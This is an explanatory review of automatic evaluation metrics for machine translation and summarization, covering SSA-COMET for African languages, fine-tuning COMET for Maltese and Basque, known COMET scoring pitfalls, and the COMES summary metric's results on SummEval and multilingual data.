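Systems translating into low-resource languages sometimes produced output in the wrong language, a problem that metrics had seldom had to handle. Some systems asked for Bhojpuri wrote a mixture of languages. The organisers used an F-score to measure how well each metric identified translations that raters had scored below 10 out of 100. For Bhojpuri, a second human rater reached 78 per cent, Claude 4 reached 61, CometKiwi 58 and COMET-22 only 30. A constant guess would have scored nearly 20. References for Maasai, another low-resource language in the task, were not ready in time for the evaluation, and the summary results pool it with Italian, so they are weak evidence about Maasai itself.

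The same year's challenge set for African languages used the data behind SSA-COMET. Most entries from the shared task had an average Spearman correlation below 0.4:

| Metric | Average Spearman correlation over 11 pairs |
|---|---|
| SSA-COMET, multi-task | 0.630 |
| AfriCOMET 1.1, multi-task | 0.552 |
| chrF | 0.506 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | 0.490 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) as judge, without reference | 0.380 |
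| COMET-22 | 0.363 |
| CometKiwi | 0.244 |

The chrF filter favours chrF here too, but that cannot explain a lead of 0.14 over COMET-22. MetricX-25-Ref scored below MetricX-24's 0.555, even though the test set had gained an easy language pair. Google built the new version on Gemma 3 instead of the older multilingual model mT5, which may have made it worse at some African languages. The only LLM judge near the top of the entry list was a mid-sized open model, so the challenge set doesn't show how a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro would have placed.

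Given these and the earlier results, the best metric depends on the language. A learned metric with a suitable encoder and ratings from similar data matches the best LLM judges tested and costs much less. If the encoder was not trained on text in the language, an LLM judge given a few examples is the strongest option, and chrF is a fair substitute. COMET-22 without further training is a poor choice in both cases.

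WMT (2026) expanded the evaluation task to 21 language pairs for its October 2026 conference. The planned baselines for marking errors are XCOMET and four LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. WMT also changed the references, which are now either machine translations corrected by people or automatically generated. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the draft's wording, so chrF and similar metrics will tend to favour the system that produced the draft over equally good systems.

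### SSA-COMET as the main metric of a 2026 benchmark

Researchers have begun to rely on SSA-COMET in place of human ratings. *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026) used it as the primary metric, with chrF as a second measure, for translations of scientific abstracts and plain-language summaries between English and six African languages. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 averaged 68.3, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 68.0 and a version of NLLB-200 trained on the new data 67.3. Confirming differences this small requires human ratings. SSA-COMET's training data has no ratings for two of the six languages, Luganda and Northern Sotho, and its Zulu ratings failed the agreement check.

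Several open models had SSA-COMET scores much higher than their chrF scores would suggest. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as a sign of "fluent but off-target" output, which chrF penalises more than SSA-COMET does. Among the open LLMs they had trained on the new data, Tiny-Aya-Global had the highest SSA-COMET score, at 64.9, but because of this mismatch they chose Gemma 2, at 57.9, as the best open LLM.

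## COMET for Maltese and Basque translation (2024)

Few research groups can collect 63,000 ratings, as the SSA-COMET team did. A small team is more likely to get several hundred from volunteers. Júlia Falcão, Claudia Borg, Nora Aranberri and Kurt Abela tested how useful so few ratings are in a 2024 paper on translation from English into Maltese and from Spanish into Basque. In the thesis behind the paper, *COMET for Low-Resource Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023), Falcão asked how well COMET-22 works for these languages and whether the new ratings could improve it. Maltese is a Semitic language written in the Latin alphabet, with elements of Italian and English, and Basque has no living relatives.

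### The volunteers' ratings

Falcão took 400 sentences per language pair from public collections of translated text and had three systems translate each one. Bilingual volunteers rated one translation at a time from 0 to 100, seeing its source sentence but not the surrounding text. To check the raters, Falcão included human translations, which should score high, and damaged ones, which should score low. After removing volunteers who failed these checks, Falcão kept 628 of 811 ratings for Maltese and 635 of 996 for Basque.

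Aranberri (2024), in *Analysis of the Annotations from a Crowd MT Evaluation Initiative*, examined the Basque ratings before this filtering. They came from 44 volunteers, half of whom had rated 11 items or fewer. Of the 742 rated translations, 389 had only one rating. The human translations averaged 66 points and the machine translations 73, possibly because volunteers prefer literal translations that are easy to check against the source. Aranberri, a professional translator, also rated the whole set and found that for some sentences a score 20 points higher or lower would have been just as defensible.

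### COMET-22 as it is, fine-tuned and trained from scratch

Falcão compared three versions of COMET on 100 held-out ratings per language: the original COMET-22, COMET-22 fine-tuned (trained further) on the new ratings (428 for Maltese, 435 for Basque), and a COMET model trained from scratch on the new ratings alone. The model trained from scratch had a smaller encoder chosen for each language. For Maltese it was mBERTu, which is multilingual BERT with extra training on Maltese text, and for Basque it was IXAmBERT, which was pretrained on Basque, Spanish and English.

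| Metric | Maltese, Spearman | Maltese, Pearson | Basque, Spearman | Basque, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.421 | 0.399 | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| COMET-22, fine-tuned | 0.542 | 0.525 | 0.354 | 0.242 |
| COMET, trained from scratch | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.172 | 0.169 |

Fine-tuning raised the Spearman correlation by 0.12 for Maltese and 0.03 for Basque. With 100 test ratings, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the Maltese gain is suggestive and the Basque gain could easily be chance. Training from scratch did about as well as fine-tuning for Maltese but clearly worse for Basque.

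The Maltese systems differed so much in quality that a metric could do well just by identifying which system produced a translation. Their average ratings were 82, 65 and 49, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, against about 29 for single ratings. A metric that gave every translation its system's average rating would therefore reach a Pearson correlation of about 14/29, or 0.48. The metric trained from scratch reached 0.527 after training on output from all three systems. Identifying the system would help less for Basque, where two of the systems were equally good.

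The Basque test set may also overlap with the training data. The 635 ratings cover at most 611 different machine translations, so some have more than one rating. Falcão selected the test items by score, not by sentence, so a translation could appear in training with one volunteer's rating and in the test set with another's.

Falcão computed segment-level correlations only for the COMET models. The n-gram metrics can be compared with the raters only through system averages:

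| System | Human rating | COMET-22 | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese: Google Translate | 82.0 | 0.743 | 44.0 | 73.7 |
| Maltese: NLLB | 65.4 | 0.694 | 24.7 | 63.0 |
| Maltese: University of Malta | 49.1 | 0.689 | 23.8 | 59.1 |
| Basque: Itzuli (Basque Government) | 82.8 | 0.837 | 15.4 | 54.2 |
| Basque: University of the Basque Country | 82.4 | 0.837 | 15.6 | 54.4 |
| Basque: NLLB | 63.6 | 0.828 | 27.2 | 56.8 |

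For Maltese, BLEU, chrF and COMET-22 all rank the systems in the same order as the volunteers did. For Basque, BLEU and chrF put NLLB first, although volunteers rated it 19 points below the other two systems. COMET-22 correctly puts it last, but only by 0.009. Three systems per language are too few for a meaningful correlation, but the n-gram metrics clearly failed on Basque. One possible reason is that the references came from public collections, which NLLB may have been trained on and partly reproduced.

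### Basque is in the encoder's pretraining text

XLM-R was pretrained on Basque but not Maltese, although Falcão describes both languages as missing from it. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, lists 270 million tokens of Basque in the pretraining text, nearly five times as much as for Hausa. Falcão's study therefore compares a language that the encoder covers with one that it does not.

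COMET-22 did better on Maltese than on Basque, although its encoder had been pretrained on Basque and not on Maltese, so coverage can't be the only factor. The wider quality gaps between the Maltese systems probably explain part of this. Maltese's alphabet and borrowed words may also have helped, since XLM-R's pretraining included Italian, English and Arabic. Coverage does fit the results of training from scratch. Changing the encoder gave COMET its first knowledge of Maltese, which may have made up for losing a million ratings from other languages. For Basque, the change replaced a large encoder that already covered the language, so COMET gained little to offset the lost ratings.

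### How the spread of the ratings shapes the scores

Falcão's main conclusion is that COMET is highly sensitive to the distribution of scores in its training data. This is because COMET is trained to minimise squared error, which does not directly reward ranking translations correctly.

Suppose five training translations are rated 82, 86, 90, 94 and 98. One model always predicts 90. Another orders all five correctly but scores each 10 points too low. Now suppose the ratings are more spread out, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the constant model predicts 50.

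| Training ratings | Mean squared error, constant model | Mean squared error, correct order but 10 points low |
|---|---|---|
| 82, 86, 90, 94, 98 | 32 | 100 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 800 | 100 |

Training on the narrow ratings favours the model that always guesses the same score, but on the wide ratings that model does eight times worse than the one that gets the order right. Noise makes the narrow ratings even harder to learn from, because if raters are off by 10 points either way, most of the differences among ratings between 82 and 98 don't reflect quality.

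The models in the study did produce narrow ranges. The fine-tuned Basque model gave scores between 0.54 and 0.82, while the human ratings in the test, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, went from 0.22 to 0.93. Some narrowing is normal, however. The predictions that minimise squared error have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{predicted}} = r\,\sigma_{\text{human}}$$

where *r* is their Pearson correlation with the ratings. For Basque this gives 0.242 × 0.16, or 0.04, and the model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.05. For Maltese it gives 0.09, and the actual figure was 0.10. The narrow scores are thus about what a weak predictor should produce. Narrowness alone does not lower a correlation either, because multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the correlation unchanged.

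To test COMET-22's sensitivity more directly, Falcão took 100 translations per language with rescaled ratings of 0.6 or less. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.421 to 0.137 for Maltese and from 0.326 to −0.011 for Basque. Falcão suggested that the model does well mainly in the range where most of its training ratings fall. But dropping the better translations lowers the correlation of any metric, because less variation in quality is left. If ratings and scores are roughly normally distributed, this alone would reduce the correlation to about 0.26 for Maltese and 0.19 for Basque. The observed correlations are between one and two standard errors lower than that, which is only weak evidence that COMET-22 does especially badly on poor translations.

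Another part of Falcão's argument probably rests on a misreading of how Unbabel scaled the ratings used to train COMET-22. Unbabel converted each rating to a z-score, its distance from that rater's average in standard deviations, and then rescaled the z-scores to run from 0 to 1. Falcão tried to reproduce this by squeezing all the z-scores into the range from −1.90 to 0.84 and raising negative values to 0, which put 52 per cent of the training ratings between 0 and 0.05. A model trained on such data would give low scores on average, yet COMET-22 usually gives about 0.8. Unbabel more likely meant −1.90 to become 0 and 0.84 to become 1. An average rating, with a z-score of 0, would then become 1.90/2.74, or 0.69, which fits the model's usual scores much better.

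Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, give cleaner evidence because they changed only the training ratings. They retrained COMET several times, removing either the best or the worst quarter of the ratings for one language pair, and scored the same translations each time. Removing the worst English-to-Chinese ratings raised the average score for that pair from 0.770 to 0.789, while removing the best lowered it to 0.751. In the real WMT data, average ratings range from 0.51 for English to Gujarati to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali, with English to German at 0.84. COMET can learn these averages along with quality, so a score of 0.75 does not mean the same thing in different language pairs. The experiment measured average scores, not rankings, so it does not show that skewed ratings make COMET worse at ordering translations within a language.

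### Other known problems with COMET scores

The same paper documents several ways in which COMET-22 gives misleading scores. The most relevant to small languages is output in the wrong language, since a system may slip into a larger related one. For English-to-Russian translation, Zouhar and colleagues replaced one system's output with other text and compared the average scores:

| Text scored as a Russian translation | COMET-22 |
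|---|---|
| The system's Russian output | 0.853 |
| Its Ukrainian output for the same sentences | 0.797 |
| Its Chinese output for the same sentences | 0.536 |
| Unrelated but fluent Russian sentences | 0.463 |
| Nothing at all | 0.316 |

Ukrainian output lowers the COMET score by only 0.056, because COMET compares meanings using an encoder designed to give similar sentences similar vectors across languages. An empty output should score 0, but COMET isn't trained on empty translations. Across eight language pairs, 21 of 12,861 real translations scored below an empty line for the same source. The score of an empty line also varies from one source to another, so the source affects the score even without a translation.

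COMET can also learn how high scores tend to be in a domain. Zouhar and colleagues put the year of the WMT contest in front of every training translation. Average ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. When they scored one test set repeatedly, changing only the year, the average rose from 0.737 with the 2019 label to 0.749 with the 2021 label. Real translations have no such label, but COMET could pick up similar cues from their style and subject.

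COMET scores also depend on the software setup. With Python 3.7, the installer silently selects an old version of the COMET package, which raised the score for the same English-to-Chinese translations from 0.862 to 0.911 and lowered the English-to-German score from 0.837 to 0.796. Storing the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 made no meaningful difference and was faster on a graphics card. Reducing them to 8 bits raised the average English-to-German score but cut COMET's agreement with raters on which of two systems was better from 0.885 to 0.385, below chance. Zouhar and colleagues found that at least 50 of the 417 papers they checked did not state which COMET model was used.

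As of mid-2026, Rei and colleagues' instructions for COMET still name wmt22-comet-da as the default, so the default model's behaviour on empty and wrong-language output is unchanged. The current package requires Python 3.8 or later, which avoids the version problem for anyone who follows the instructions. The 2024 tests did not include XCOMET or DocCOMET. Zouhar and colleagues released SacreCOMET, a separate tool that records the model, software version and number format behind a score. For the other problems, they recommend running a language identifier, setting empty and wrong-language outputs to 0 before averaging, and reporting chrF or BLEU as a cross-check.

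### What a few thousand ratings can buy

Before turning to Maltese and Basque, Falcão fine-tuned COMET-22 on larger sets for four language pairs missing from its training ratings. XLM-R covers all the languages involved. The table shows Spearman correlations on 200 test ratings per pair:

| New ratings | Ukrainian to English | English to Icelandic | Hausa to English | English to Hausa | Average |
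|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.589 | 0.159 | 0.190 | 0.241 |
| 400 | 0.038 | 0.591 | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.232 |
| 4,000 | 0.123 | 0.657 | 0.156 | 0.255 | 0.298 |
| 10,000 | 0.139 | 0.673 | 0.114 | 0.270 | 0.299 |

On average, fine-tuning on 400 ratings gave no gain, 4,000 gave a gain of 0.06, and another 6,000 added nothing further. Hausa to English did not improve at any size. Scores before fine-tuning varied far more between language pairs than the gains did. Falcão attributes the high score for Icelandic to its kinship with English, but XLM-R was also trained on nine times as much Icelandic as Hausa. These results may understate the value of fine-tuning, because Falcão rescaled the ratings with the doubtful method described above, which turns many different low ratings into the same 0. Each translation also had only one rater. For Maltese and Basque, Falcão switched to a method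 that keeps the ratings in order.

Better human ratings may help more. For *IndicMT Eval* (2022), Sai, Dixit and colleagues had language experts mark the errors in 7,000 translations from English into five Indian languages, 1,400 per language, after pilot tests with crowd workers produced inconsistent ratings. An existing COMET model already had an average Kendall's tau of 0.402 with the experts' ratings, against 0.250 for chrF++ and 0.282 for the best version of BERTScore. Fine-tuning COMET on the experts' ratings raised the correlation further, and the new metric also beat the original on some Indian languages that it had not been trained on. However, *How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?* (2024) found that most COMET models did poorly on Maithili, even though some had been trained on ratings involving Hindi, a close relative written in the same script.

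A team with a few thousand ratings in a new language can therefore expect fine-tuning to raise the rank correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, though sometimes it brings no gain. The team should first check whether the encoder covers the language. If it doesn't, changing the encoder may help more than the ratings. Li and colleagues gained far more on their own test set by combining a suitable encoder with 50,000 ratings for African languages. Training from scratch on a few hundred ratings makes sense only as an experiment. The team should also choose translations of widely varying quality, from several systems, so that the ratings don't cluster near the top.

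Part of the budget has to go to testing. If the scores of the original and fine-tuned metrics correlate at 0.8, a reliable test of a 0.06 gain needs nearly 900 ratings not used in training. These should cover different source sentences from the training data and, if possible, come from different raters. In *Neural metrics for machine translation quality evaluation awaiting Basque*, Aranberri concludes that COMET could probably become useful for Basque translation with enough data. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* describes a large national effort that collected over a million individual ratings, which the researchers averaged and filtered to 221,941 rated translations in 13 languages.

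## COMES: COMET retrained on summary ratings (2022)

The experiments on African languages, Maltese and Basque changed COMET's encoder and the languages of its ratings, but still used only ratings of translations. Mondshine and colleagues hypothesised that a metric trained on summaries would judge summaries better, and testing this requires ratings of summaries. Krubiński and Pecina (2022) had already run a small test in *From COMET to COMES*. They kept COMET's design, trained it on ratings of English summaries, and called the result COMES (Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Evaluation of Summarization). The WMT contests had produced about 800,000 rated translations, while the largest collections of rated summaries had tens of thousands of ratings at most, so they wanted to know whether the translation ratings could make up for the shortage.

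### SummEval and its expert ratings

The summary ratings came from *SummEval*, a public collection by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2021). They drew 100 articles at random from the test set of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of English news articles with short human-written summaries. People then rated recent systems' summaries of these articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence (the sentences build on one another), fluency (each sentence is well formed), consistency (the article supports every statement) and relevance (the summary picks out the important content). The ratings cover 17 sets of outputs, although Fabbri and colleagues count 16 systems, probably because Pegasus appears in two versions.

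The same summary can get very different ratings for the four qualities. One article reports that a guard at Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover, but a system wrote that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary 4.7 for fluency, 3.7 for relevance, 2.7 for coherence and 2.0 for consistency.

Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary, and the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. The crowd workers gave the manhole-cover summary between 3.2 and 4.0 on all four qualities, as if they were rating a single overall impression. Krubiński and Pecina used only the expert ratings. The experts' agreement was low at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41. In a second round they could see one another's scores and reconsidered the outliers, which raised alpha to 0.71. Some of that agreement may come from experts adjusting their scores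 towards their colleagues'.

### Four scores from one network

COMES has the same design as COMET, with XLM-R large as the encoder, except that its regressor outputs four scores, one for each quality, rather than a single score. It uses the article as the source and the human-written summary as the reference, whereas the 2025 study of eight languages gave COMET no article.

Training reduces the average squared error over all four ratings:

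$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4}(\hat{y}_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

For the manhole-cover summary, the lowest mean squared error a metric with a single output could achieve is 1.04, by predicting the average of the four ratings, about 3.3. A metric with four outputs could reduce the error to zero.

Krubiński and Pecina trained one version of COMES from XLM-R, using only summary ratings. They started the other from wmt21-comet-da, a COMET model from the year before COMET-22 that had already been trained on translation ratings. They also made a reference-free form of each. For comparison, they ran wmt21-comet-da and its reference-free counterpart without further training.

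SummEval had to serve for both training and testing, so COMES used ten-fold cross-validation. Each of ten models trained on 80 of the 100 articles, used 10 to decide when to stop, and scored the remaining 10. Every summary was therefore scored by a model that had not trained on its article. With 11 references per article, 17 outputs and 3 experts, each model had 80 × 11 × 17 × 3 = 44,880 training instances. These contain only 1,360 different summaries, because each summary appears 33 times, once for each combination of reference and expert.

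The groups separate the articles but not the systems, so every model was trained on summaries from all 17 systems and then scored other summaries from the same 17. As with the Maltese translations, a metric can gain from recognising patterns in a system's output, and this helps most at system level, where Krubiński and Pecina measured their results.

### Results on SummEval

The table gives Kendall's tau between the average metric scores and the average expert ratings of the 17 systems.

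| Metric | Training ratings | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-3 | none | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.509 | 0.353 |
| chrF | none | 0.397 | 0.529 | 0.465 | 0.588 |
| BERTScore | none | 0.206 | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.427 |
| COMET | translations | 0.574 | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.677 |
| COMES | summaries | **0.691** | 0.721 | 0.583 | **0.721** |
| COMES, pretrained | both | 0.647 | 0.441 | 0.627 | **0.721** |
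| COMET, reference-free | translations | 0.412 | 0.721 | **0.701** | 0.544 |
| COMES, reference-free | summaries | 0.662 | **0.765** | 0.613 | 0.706 |
| COMES, pretrained, reference-free | both | **0.691** | 0.485 | 0.613 | 0.691 |

The original COMET, though trained only on translations, does better on coherence and relevance than any of the older metrics that Fabbri and colleagues tested. Retraining it on summaries raises its correlations for all four qualities. The gain is very large for consistency (0.235 to 0.721) and modest for the other three.

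Converting tau back into pairs shows how modest. Seventeen systems make 136 pairs, and if there are no ties, the number of pairs in the right order is

$$P = \frac{136\,(1+\tau)}{2}$$

For relevance, COMES orders 117 pairs of systems as the experts did, only three more than COMET. For coherence, COMES matches the experts on 115 pairs and COMET on 107. For consistency, COMES matches them on 117 and COMET on 84.

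The gain in consistency is not very impressive. ROUGE-3 orders 116 pairs correctly, and the reference-free COMET, which was not trained on any summaries, orders 117. Twelve of the 17 systems had average consistency ratings between 4.82 and 4.99 out of 5, so almost half of the pairs compare systems that the experts found nearly equal. The highest-rated systems mostly copy whole sentences from the article, which makes a false statement unlikely. Fabbri and colleagues calculated the average length of the passages that each summary copies, and this length alone has a tau of 0.65 with consistency. COMES may therefore have learned to recognise copying rather than to check facts.

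Plain COMET's poor result on consistency is probably due to its references. Many CNN/DailyMail reference summaries are strings of bullet points, some with links or teasers for other articles. The experts rated the references 4.47 for consistency, lower than 14 of the 17 systems, and 3.26 for coherence, lower than 12. Similarity to such a reference is a poor sign of quality, although the ten extra references reduce the problem.

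Pretraining on translation ratings did not help. It lowered the tau for consistency from 0.721 to 0.441, and both versions of COMES averaged 0.665 over the other three qualities.

All these values are uncertain. Deutsch and colleagues resampled the SummEval articles and found a 95 per cent interval for ROUGE-2's tau from −0.09 to 0.84. Even the experts' ranking of the systems depends on which articles they read, and rankings from two random sets of 100 articles would have a tau of at most about 0.8 to 0.85. Krubiński and Pecina did not test whether COMES differs significantly from COMET, and with intervals this wide, the gains of 0.04 to 0.12 on coherence, fluency and relevance could be due to chance.

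### Other English summaries

Krubiński and Pecina also tested COMES on three other English datasets, to see whether it works on summaries from other systems, rated by other people. They left out articles that also occur in SummEval.

REALSumm has 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with summaries from 25 systems. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) split each reference into short facts, about ten on average, and had crowd workers mark which of them each summary contained instead of grading it. One reference about a football match has 13 facts, including the score and a player's use of a megaphone after the game, and one system's summary contained 7 of them. Only facts from the reference count, so including other material doesn't lower a summary's score.

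The other two datasets come from OpenAI. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked trained raters to score summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, coverage, accuracy and coherence. Some summaries were of CNN/DailyMail articles, and the others were of Reddit posts from TL;DR, a collection of posts with short summaries by their authors.

The table gives system-level tau. For COMES, it shows the relevance output, the closest of the four outputs to overall quality, averaged over the ten cross-validation models.

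| Metric | REALSumm, facts covered | CNN/DailyMail, overall | CNN/DailyMail, coherence | TL;DR, overall | TL;DR, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | **0.779** | 0.647 | 0.464 | 0.545 | 0.333 |
| BERTScore | 0.538 | 0.621 | 0.464 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
| COMET | 0.457 | 0.843 | 0.425 | **0.727** | 0.273 |
| COMET, reference-free | 0.745 | **0.922** | 0.477 | 0.545 | **0.394** |
| COMES | 0.481 | 0.774 | 0.627 | 0.600 | 0.315 |
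| COMES, pretrained | 0.409 | 0.379 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.282 |
| COMES, reference-free | 0.490 | 0.695 | 0.646 | 0.533 | 0.315 |
| COMES, pretrained, reference-free | 0.460 | 0.493 | **0.678** | 0.555 | 0.385 |

For overall quality, plain COMET beats every version of COMES on both CNN/DailyMail and TL;DR. On REALSumm, COMES beats plain COMET, narrowly with its relevance output and more clearly with its consistency output (0.561), but reference-free COMET is far ahead of both. ROUGE-2 recall scores highest on REALSumm, at 0.853. This is unsurprising, because it counts how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the summary, and the raters counted how many of the reference's facts appear there.

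COMES keeps one clear advantage over COMET on CNN/DailyMail, where its relevance output correlates with coherence ratings at 0.627, against 0.425 for COMET. On Reddit posts the figures are 0.315 and 0.273, and the reference-free COMET does better than both. The news summaries resemble those in SummEval, so the advantage may be limited to that kind of text.

The four outputs of COMES do not reliably measure the qualities they are named after. On CNN/DailyMail, the coherence output had a tau of only 0.264 with human ratings of coherence, the lowest of the four outputs. Its tau with overall quality was −0.204, so it ranked more pairs of systems incorrectly than correctly. A user with no human ratings could not know in advance that the relevance output would work and the coherence output would not. The pretrained version was steadier. On TL;DR, its coherence output had a tau of 0.682 with overall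 quality, compared with −0.058 for the version trained only on summaries. Pretraining on translations seems to have protected COMES against some effects of narrow training data, though not enough to beat COMET.

The TL;DR values for ROUGE, BERTScore and COMET are all multiples of 1/33, which is consistent with 12 systems compared in 66 pairs. COMET's lead over ROUGE-L on TL;DR (0.727 against 0.606) comes from only four pairs.

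In *From COMET to COMES*, slides for a talk to Unbabel and a Lisbon research group, Krubiński and Pecina (2023) advised researchers to use the reference-free COMET for summaries. The results support this for English news but less so for Reddit posts, where its tau with overall quality was 0.545, compared with 0.922 for news. One likely reason is that copying works well only for news, so a metric that rewards closeness to the source would do well only there. Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, while simple copying did badly on Reddit posts.

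Such reversals also affect metrics that aren't trained on ratings. Bhandari and colleagues found that MoverScore was among the best metrics on summaries from 2008 and 2009, but ROUGE-2 was significantly better on their newer collection.

### German, Spanish, Turkish, French and Russian

For other languages, Krubiński and Pecina used Multi_SummEval, a set of ratings that Koto and colleagues had collected in eight languages. Krubiński and Pecina took the five languages whose articles come from MLSUM, a multilingual news collection. Each language has 135 articles, and two systems summarised each article, giving 270 summaries. Two systems are too few for a system-level correlation, so the figures are Pearson correlations over individual summaries.

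Koto and colleagues had raters compare each summary with the reference, without seeing the article. The raters scored from 1 to 100 how much of the summary's information appeared in the reference (focus) and how much of the reference's information appeared in the summary (coverage).

Krubiński and Pecina also trained a multilingual COMES. They had no expert ratings in the five languages, so they machine-translated SummEval into each one, kept the original ratings, and continued training the COMET model on both the translations and the English original.

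The table gives focus before the slash and coverage after it. The ROUGE and BERTScore figures come from Koto and colleagues, and the COMES rows again show the relevance output.

| Metric | German | Spanish | Turkish | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.58 |
| BERTScore (multilingual BERT) | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.70 |
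| BERTScore (XLM-R large) | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.42 / 0.66 |
| COMET | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.45 |
| COMET, reference-free | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.27 | 0.01 / −0.03 | 0.10 / 0.24 |
| COMES | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.38 | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.26 |
| COMES, pretrained | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.15 |
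| COMES, pretrained, with translated ratings | 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.06 / 0.23 |

Plain COMET beats every version of COMES in all five languages, usually by a wide margin. In Turkish, the only one of the five that Mondshine and colleagues class as low-resource, the correlation for focus is 0.64 for COMET and 0.25 for COMES. With 270 summaries, the standard error of each correlation is at most about 0.06, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. But COMET does worse than ROUGE-1 in all ten comparisons.

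The row for BERTScore with XLM-R large is the most informative because COMET has the same encoder. The 2025 study of eight languages lacked this comparison. BERTScore leads COMET by an average of 0.11 for focus and 0.18 for coverage, and COMET matches it only for focus in Russian. The comparison somewhat favours BERTScore, because Koto and colleagues chose the layer that correlated best with these same ratings. They also used BERTScore's precision for focus and its recall for coverage, whereas COMET gives one score for both. Still, training on translation ratings brought no visible benefit here. The raters judged how far the content of two texts overlapped, which ROUGE and BERTScore measure directly.

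The raters' task probably also explains why the reference-free COMET has correlations near zero in several languages, since the metric compares the summary with an article that the raters had not read. This does not explain why the reference-free COMET did well on REALSumm, where the ratings also depended on the reference. However, that result was at system level, where a metric can succeed by identifying the systems that copy most from the article.

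The evaluations in English and in other languages also differed in rating method and in the level at which correlation was computed. Krubiński and Pecina did not run COMES on the English part of Multi_SummEval, which would have separated the effect of language from the effects of those two differences. Because the dataset is so small, they leave open whether COMET and COMES are useful for other languages.

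### Memorising 100 articles

COMES was a large network trained on few examples. To see how easily it could overfit, Krubiński and Pecina trained it on all 100 SummEval articles and then scored the same articles. Its average tau over the four qualities was 0.91, against 0.68 in cross-validation. The version pretrained on translations reached 0.79, against 0.61 in cross-validation.

This result shows that the model can memorise the ratings, which is why the cross-validation was necessary. It does not prove that memorisation caused the failures in the other tests, but those tests suggest it did, since the version of COMES that did best on consistency in SummEval also had the most erratic outputs on other data. Its training data covered one news collection in one language, three experts, and systems from a period of about two years. The 33 copies of each summary add little variety, because only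 the reference and the expert change.

The standard deviations that Krubiński and Pecina report for COMES, mostly below 0.1, come from running the ten models on the same test data. They therefore measure how much the result depends on which SummEval articles each model trained on, not how much it would change with other test articles or systems.

### The 512-token limit

COMET's encoder reads at most 512 tokens of each text. Translated sentences seldom come near this limit, but news articles often exceed it. Krubiński and Pecina found that only 48 per cent of the SummEval articles fit completely, although the model still reads 92 per cent of the tokens on average. They hoped that the loss was not significant, which is plausible for news, since journalists usually put the main facts first. Truncation would affect the scores much more for summaries of long reports whose conclusions come at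 the end.

The token limit cannot explain why COMES did worse than COMET, because both have it. It matters more for reference-free metrics, which depend entirely on the article. According to *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, CometKiwi, Unbabel's later reference-free metric, must fit the source and output together into 512 tokens, while the older reference-free COMET allows 512 for each.

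Researchers have found ways around the limit for translation. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) proposes SEGALE, which splits a long document and its translation into sentences, matches them, and scores each pair with an existing metric. This does not work for summaries, because most sentences of the article have no counterpart in the summary. *Long-context Reference-based MT Quality Estimation* (2025) instead trains COMET's estimator on longer examples made from several sentences. That would prepare the metric for longer inputs, but the ratings are still of translations.

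### What happens to a rating when the summary is translated

The multilingual COMES relied on the assumption that a rating remains valid when a machine translates the summary. This is doubtful for some qualities, such as fluency. One summary in SummEval ends a sentence with "caught on camera camera camera", and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency. If a translation system drops the repetition, the training data will contain a fluent German sentence with a rating of 1.7. A system can also introduce an error into a summary that the experts rated 5.

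Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2022), in *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, tested the assumption that summary ratings remain valid after translation. They machine-translated all the rated SummEval articles, summaries and references into French, German, Italian, Spanish, Afrikaans, Hindi and Russian. They scored the translated summaries with eight automatic metrics and correlated the scores with the original English ratings. If the ratings remain valid, each metric should correlate with them about as well as it does in English.

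An ordinary significance test cannot establish this, because it may find no difference simply for lack of data. Braun and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which has to show that the difference between the two correlations is smaller than a margin Δ:

$$-\Delta < \tau_{\text{English}} - \tau_{\text{translated}} < \Delta$$

BERTScore, for example, has a tau of 0.28 with coherence in English. With a margin of 0.05, the data must show that its true value in German lies between 0.23 and 0.33.

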